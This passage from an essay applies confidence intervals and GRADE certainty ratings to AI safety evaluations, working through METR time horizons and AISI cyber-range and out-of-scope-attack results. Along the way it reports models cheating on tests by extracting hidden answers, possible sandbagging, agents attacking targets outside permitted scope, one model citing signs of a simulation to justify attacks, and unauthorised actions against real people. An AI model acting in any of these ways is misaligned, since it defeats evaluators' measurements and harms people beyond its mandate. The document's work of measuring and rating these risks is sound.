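They would have to state the threshold separately. Miller's power calculation comes close to requiring one, because the evaluator must first choose a difference worth detecting, such as 3 points. But that difference helps judge the final result only if the evaluator publishes it and explains why it matters.

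### Cost, secrecy and false authority

Repeated runs are expensive when a model works on each task for hours, as in AISI's network attack. But calculating an interval from the existing attempts takes almost no effort, and a wide interval is most informative when the evaluator can't afford more data. The expense is a good reason to do few runs, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many were done. It may also be a reason to claim only that a model can complete a task, without estimating how often it will.

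Developers may also worry that publishing item-level results will expose a private test, but the results need not include the questions. An evaluator can replace item names with random codes, as long as the codes are the same for every model and related items share a label. To compare two models on independent items, readers can calculate the paired interval from four counts: the items both models solved, neither solved, only the first solved, and only the second solved. Clustered items require more detail, and results from a very small or sensitive test may still reveal something about a model's weaknesses. In these cases, the evaluator can publish the clustered standard error of the difference and have an independent reviewer check it, though other readers will have to trust the calculation.

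An error bar can also make a bad test look scientific. This is the most serious objection, because the usual interval for generalized accuracy treats the items as a random sample, and benchmark creators rarely choose them that way. In Bean and colleagues' survey, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. A confidence interval also doesn't account for mistakes in running a test, such as the misconfigured evaluations that led OpenAI to revise Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, in September 2026.

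Arawjo suggests in a footnote that viewers' excessive caution with 95% intervals may be justified, since benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability. But a wider error bar is a poor way to account for an invalid test. Leaked answers may raise a score by 20 points, while extra caution about random error allows for perhaps one or two. Widening the bar also combines random error with poor validity, which GRADE keeps apart, so readers cannot tell whether the evaluators need more items or a better test. Leaving out the error bar would not make the test more valid, and readers would know even less about how far the score could be wrong.

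## AI risk thresholds, and two results rated against them

A confidence interval can inform a safety decision only if someone has specified the value that would change the decision. AI developers set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that list which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so evaluators have to choose a measurable proxy for each one.

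### Thresholds in safety frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit new security flaws in many hardened systems without step-by-step human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target. Google DeepMind's framework also defines its "critical capability levels" in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's framework is mostly verbal but includes one of the few numbers, a sustained twofold acceleration of the company's own research.

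Evaluators can count how many simulated networks a model takes over, but they then have to decide what count is close enough to "many hardened systems", because the threshold gives no number. GRADE raters face the same problem when a trial measures blood pressure but the decision concerns strokes, and they account for it when they rate indirectness. A precise score on a poor substitute is still weak evidence about the capability the framework describes.

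Anthropic's number is clearer but hard to measure, because someone must estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. Suppose a study found a 1.6-fold acceleration, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.4. The result would show that AI was speeding up the research, but not whether it had doubled the pace.

### Showing that a capability is present

A few runs can be enough to show that a model is able to do something. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in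 all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's first success proved that it could take over this network. It succeeded in all 12 runs, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate starts at 74%, but that applies only under the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was responding to alarms. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, and more runs would have repeated that error.

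### Ruling a capability out

Sol's failures on the same network are harder to interpret. If Sol also had 12 runs and failed them all, its success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 22% (the one-sided 95% bound). It might also have succeeded with more time, better tools or a human helper. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes the capability that a test measures, so a model that fails under one limit may succeed under a higher one. A model could even underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

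OpenAI added a similar warning about safety tests to its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It wrote that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

These problems affect what a test must achieve. To rule a capability in, evaluators need the lower end of the interval to be above the threshold. To rule it out, they need the upper end to be below. Each claim concerns only one end, so a one-sided bound is enough:

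upper 95% bound = score + 1.645 × standard error

lower 95% bound = score − 1.645 × standard error

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve more than half of a large stock of hacking tasks, and tests it on 100 of them. A model that solves 41 has an upper bound of 49%, which rules the capability out as far as random error goes. A model that solves 59 has a lower bound of 51%, which rules it in. For any score from 42 to 58, the result is inconclusive. With 400 tasks, the inconclusive range shrinks to 46% to 54%.

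A developer must therefore decide in advance what to do when a result is too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A small test favours release if safeguards are required only once the capability has been shown to be present. It favours caution if safeguards are required until the capability has been ruled out, which also gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test.

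### Safety margins

Progress between tests is another reason, besides random error, to act before a score reaches the dangerous level. Developers train new models and build better tools, so a capability that is safely below the threshold today may be above it by the next test. Google DeepMind's framework has allowed for this with an "alert threshold", set to warn before a model reaches the critical level.

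The size of the margin depends on the rate of progress and the time between tests. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months and the next test is six months away, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, by then. A developer that must have safeguards in place at 40 hours should therefore set its alert threshold at about 14 hours. It should compare the upper bound of its estimate with that threshold, because the margin allows only for progress, not for random error.

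### "Cannot rule out" in August, Critical in September

OpenAI treated the undecided range as a reason for caution with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that point the company had not shown that Astra was over the threshold.

OpenAI had that evidence by 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* describes how Astra built a complete attack that broke out of a web browser, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded from its investigation that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

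The September decision did not need a success rate, because the threshold concerns what a model can do and successful attacks are direct evidence of that. Someone still had to judge whether these attacks covered "many" systems. The August announcement was more like a result whose confidence interval includes the threshold, but it rested on expert judgement rather than a published interval, so an outsider could not have checked how near the model was to being ruled in or out.

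### The costs of a missed danger and a false alarm

How sure a developer needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is over the dangerous level, M the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and F the cost of restricting a safe model for nothing. Without safeguards, the expected cost is p × M. With safeguards that fully prevent the harm, it is (1 − p) × F. Safeguards are worth having when

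p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M)

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Add safeguards if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

The usual 95% confidence level suits a decision in which a missed danger is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. This treats the confidence level as a probability, which is strictly valid only for a Bayesian interval. No one chose the 95% convention with AI in mind. A developer who believes a missed danger would be a thousand times worse than a false alarm should require far more confidence before declaring a model safe.

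The ratio also depends on the safeguard. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so it is worth adding at a low probability of danger, whereas cancelling a release is justified only at a higher one. If a safeguard would prevent only half of the harm, M is effectively halved. A framework that attaches a single set of measures to a single threshold cannot account for these differences.

Developers can lower the threshold or require more confidence to allow for how harmful a missed danger would be, but they should be careful about doing both for the same reason. If a team lowers its limit from 40 hours to 20 because missing a danger would be so harmful, and then requires 99.9% confidence for the same reason, it will restrict many harmless models without having decided to.

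### Rating Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon

METR measures ability as a time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines the 50% horizon as the time that people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not the time for which the model can keep running. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes people t hours is

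P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. No framework has a threshold in these units, so this section uses 8 hours (a working day) and 40 hours (a working week) as illustrative thresholds.

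If the threshold is 8 hours, the estimate is above it, and the claim to rate is that the horizon exceeds a working day. The whole interval is also above 8 hours, so a rater would not lower the certainty for imprecision. But the interval starts only half an hour above the threshold, and GRADE advises raters to record such close calls.

If the threshold is 40 hours, the estimate is below it, and the claim becomes that the horizon is shorter than a working week. The interval extends to 55 hours, so the rater lowers the certainty by at least one level. GRADE's check on the wording suggests lowering it by two, which would give "may be below 40 hours". Lowering it by only one level would mean writing that the horizon is "likely" below 40 hours, which is hard to defend when METR describes 16 hours as a minimum.

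METR calls the figure a minimum because its tests contain few tasks that long. Only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Estimates in that range depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observed results. The upper end of 55 hours is therefore much less trustworthy than the lower end of 8.5 hours, but ruling out a capability depends on the upper end.

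The shape of the curve has caused problems before. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, give or take 15 points, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The critique also objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines or competition between countries from only 14 samples. A sampling interval accounts for a small sample by widening, but it assumes that the curve has the right form, so it does not account for a poor fit.

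The choice of a 50% success rate matters as well. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 29% of tasks that take people 40 hours. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

A rater could also turn the interval into a rough probability. Treating the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a 7% to 10% chance that the horizon is above 40 hours, depending on how the rater handles the interval's asymmetry. A developer should then treat the model as below the threshold if a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, but as above it if a missed danger is 19 times as bad.

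### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

A time horizon's confidence interval may leave out the largest source of uncertainty. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on its standard test software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

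METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon (95% interval) | Above 8 hours? | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Too imprecise to say | Probably not |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes | Too imprecise to say |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

The standard interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so its upper end is 3.5 times the estimate of 11.3 hours. Changing the scoring from failure to success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Someone who saw only the estimate and its interval could not tell how heavily the result depends on the scoring rule. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not settle which rule to use.

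Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so this compromise was less neutral than it looks. The remaining tasks set no useful upper limit, which is why the upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finished the work as instructed, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model got the required result by any means. For ruling out a danger, this higher figure works as a worst case, much as medical researchers sometimes check a trial by assuming that every patient who dropped out did badly. The choice of scoring rule would not matter if even the worst case were below the threshold, but here it matters a great deal. However, the worst case overstates research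 ability, because finding a leaked answer is not the same as doing weeks of work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using this outside evidence is reasonable, but it means the strength of the conclusion depends on those scores and that trend much more than on the interval.

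### Rating a comparison of out-of-scope attacks

The second result compares two models. In September 2026 AISI reported how often OpenAI models carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside the permitted scope of a simulated hacking exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no real system was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

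The precision of this comparison depends on the number of runs, which the percentages alone don't show. The two figures could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or 28 and 6 in 96, but the design suggests about 450 runs per model. AISI generated 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. It set aside the ten that had provoked the most out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range. Exactly 450 runs cannot produce both percentages, but the loss of a few runs would explain this. For example, 131 and 28 attacks in 448 runs each would fit.

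With 48 runs each, the risk ratio is 4.7. The standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/14 − 1/48 + 1/3 − 1/48) ≈ 0.60

and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 15. It excludes 1, so raters who use the null as their threshold would not rate down at the first step. In absolute terms, the difference is 23 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 38 by Newcombe's method, which would also clear an MID of 5 points.

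But the effect is large enough to trigger GRADE's second check. Sol's rate is 79% lower than Astra's, well beyond the 40% that GRADE accepts as plausible, and the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end. The rule then suggests considering two levels down. Other assumptions about the runs give different ratings:

| Assumption for each model | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Upper end divided by lower end | Levels down under the large-effect rule |
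|---|---|---|---|
| 48 independent runs | 4.7 (1.4 to 15) | 10.6 | Consider two |
| 96 independent runs | 4.7 (2.0 to 10.8) | 5.3 | Consider two |
| 448 independent runs | 4.7 (3.2 to 6.9) | 2.2 | One |
| 90 scenarios, with five identical results in each | 4.7 (2.0 to 11) | 5.6 | Consider two |

The third row is still rated down one level because the total of about 900 runs is below the optimal information size (OIS). For a 25% relative reduction, the OIS is roughly 1,100 runs with Astra's rate as the baseline and 6,600 with Sol's.

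The last row allows for clustering. When each scenario has m runs whose results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five runs per scenario, a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to make the interval's upper end three times its lower end. Astra's success rate seems to vary between scenarios. It completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%) in the ten scenarios that AISI had set aside, compared with 29% overall.

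If Astra and Sol faced the same scenarios, anyone with the results for each scenario could probably narrow the interval with a paired comparison.

Counting cases and counting runs can lead to different conclusions, as an incident in AISI's own testing shows. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such cases, 17 in the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in the 35 that used Sol. If every case is treated as independent, Mythos 5's rate is 6.9 times Sol's, with an interval from 1.6 to 30. But the 19 cases came from only 10 runs, 9 with Mythos 5 and 1 with Sol. Counting runs instead of cases gives a ratio of 7.3, with an interval from just under 1 to 55, so equal rates can no longer be ruled out.

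For the simulated attacks, rating down two levels would be too harsh if there were about 450 runs. GRADE's large-effect rule is meant for implausible results, and a big difference between two generations of AI model is not implausible in itself. The interval excludes equal rates under every assumption in the table. Clustering is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect, and it might justify rating down one level. The conclusion would then be that Astra likely carries out such attacks more often than Sol in scenarios of this kind.

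A claim about Astra alone is even better supported. Even with only 48 runs, the Wilson interval for its attack rate is 18% to 43%. If a developer would tolerate such behaviour in at most 1% of runs, the whole interval is far above the threshold, so random error doesn't affect the conclusion.

### What the comparison leaves out

None of these intervals accounts for how the simulation may differ from real use. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes cited signs of a simulation to justify attacking. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of the behaviour and may partly explain the increase from Sol to Astra, but they cannot tell how much. On the other hand, some runs exhausted their budget before the model had finished, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

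The instructions affected the rate of completed attacks more than the choice of model did. When AISI added a sentence to the ten most provocative scenarios stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a sixfold drop, compared with a 4.7-fold difference between Astra and Sol. A developer's risk therefore depends on whether they always include that sentence.

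The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts missing from the overview of OpenAI's system card. Across 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73. If each model did all the tasks and the flags were independent, the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's is 0.47, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.70. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, so the two tests must measure different things. OpenAI counted many kinds of misconduct in ordinary coding work, while AISI looked for one kind in hacking exercises designed to provoke it.

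Someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on a company's code would have to rate the AISI evidence down a second time, for indirectness. The evidence could start at high certainty because the evaluators controlled the conditions, as in a trial. Rating it down one level for imprecision and one for indirectness would leave it at low certainty, meaning that Astra may be more likely than Sol to attack outside targets in such work.

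### Objections and replies

The examples of Sol and Astra support the objection that rating imprecision is a distraction, because errors of validity are often much larger than random error. Cheating alone could spoil many results. The AI Security Institute found that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some of its hacking evaluations, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). GRADE addresses the objection in principle, since imprecision is only one of its five reasons for rating down and raters must also consider the others. In practice, readers pay more attention to a published interval than to a paragraph on cheating, because the interval is a number. Evaluators can reduce the problem by recalculating the result under each defensible scoring rule, as METR did for Sol. Where the spread between rules is wider than the interval, they should report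 the spread in the headline.

AI models also change faster than evidence about them can accumulate. A review of a heart drug can pool trials from several decades because the molecule stays the same. By December 2026, AISI was testing the successor to the Astra model it had reported on in September. Engadget reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

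Rapid change is a good reason to put a date and a model version on every rating, but a weaker reason to accept small samples. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. A hundred such runs would cost about $17,000 and could finish within days if evaluators had enough copies of the network. AISI has also published a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Different networks are harder to obtain than more runs, since this one took five months to build. Rapid change therefore limits how far evaluators can generalise more than it limits how precisely they can measure one model on one test.

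Readers may mistake low certainty for low risk. An official who reads "low-certainty evidence that the model is dangerous" could conclude that the model is probably safe. Zeng and colleagues describe a medical example that shows why this is a mistake. In a review of two ways to replace a heart valve, the best estimate was that inserting the valve through the tip of the heart led to 5.7 more deaths per 100 patients than open surgery. The interval ran from 1.6 fewer deaths to 15.3 more, so the evidence for an increase was of low certainty. The best estimate was still a serious harm, and the true figure could be much worse.

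GRADE's standard wording helps a little, because "may increase deaths" is harder to mistake for safety than "low certainty". For AI decisions, evaluators could also rate the opposite claim. If the data neither establish a dangerous capability nor exclude it, evaluators should report that the model may have the capability and that the tests have not ruled it out.

Perhaps evaluators should state the probability that a model exceeds the threshold instead of giving a rating. The rule for weighing consequences needs a probability, which four levels of certainty don't provide. A probability also doesn't change suddenly when an interval just touches a threshold, as a rating does. A developer learns more from a 7% to 10% chance that Mythos Preview's horizon is above 40 hours than from "rated down two levels".

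The difficulty is that a probability calculated from an interval inherits everything that the interval omits. The same calculation for Sol gives about a 2.5% chance of a horizon above 40 hours if cheating counts as failure, and about 75% if METR leaves the attempts out. If it counts as success, the chance is close to 100%. A single figure has to weight the three. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the answer is

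0.60 × 0.025 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 34%

Almost all of this probability comes from the two scoring rules that METR does not normally use, and the weights depend on judgement. Someone who gave the standard method 90% of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two would get about 11%. A GRADE rating also depends on judgements, but raters must list them separately, whereas readers can't see them in "34%" alone. For decisions where errors have serious and unequal consequences, a probability is still more useful than a rating, provided that evaluators also publish the weights and the result under each scoring rule.
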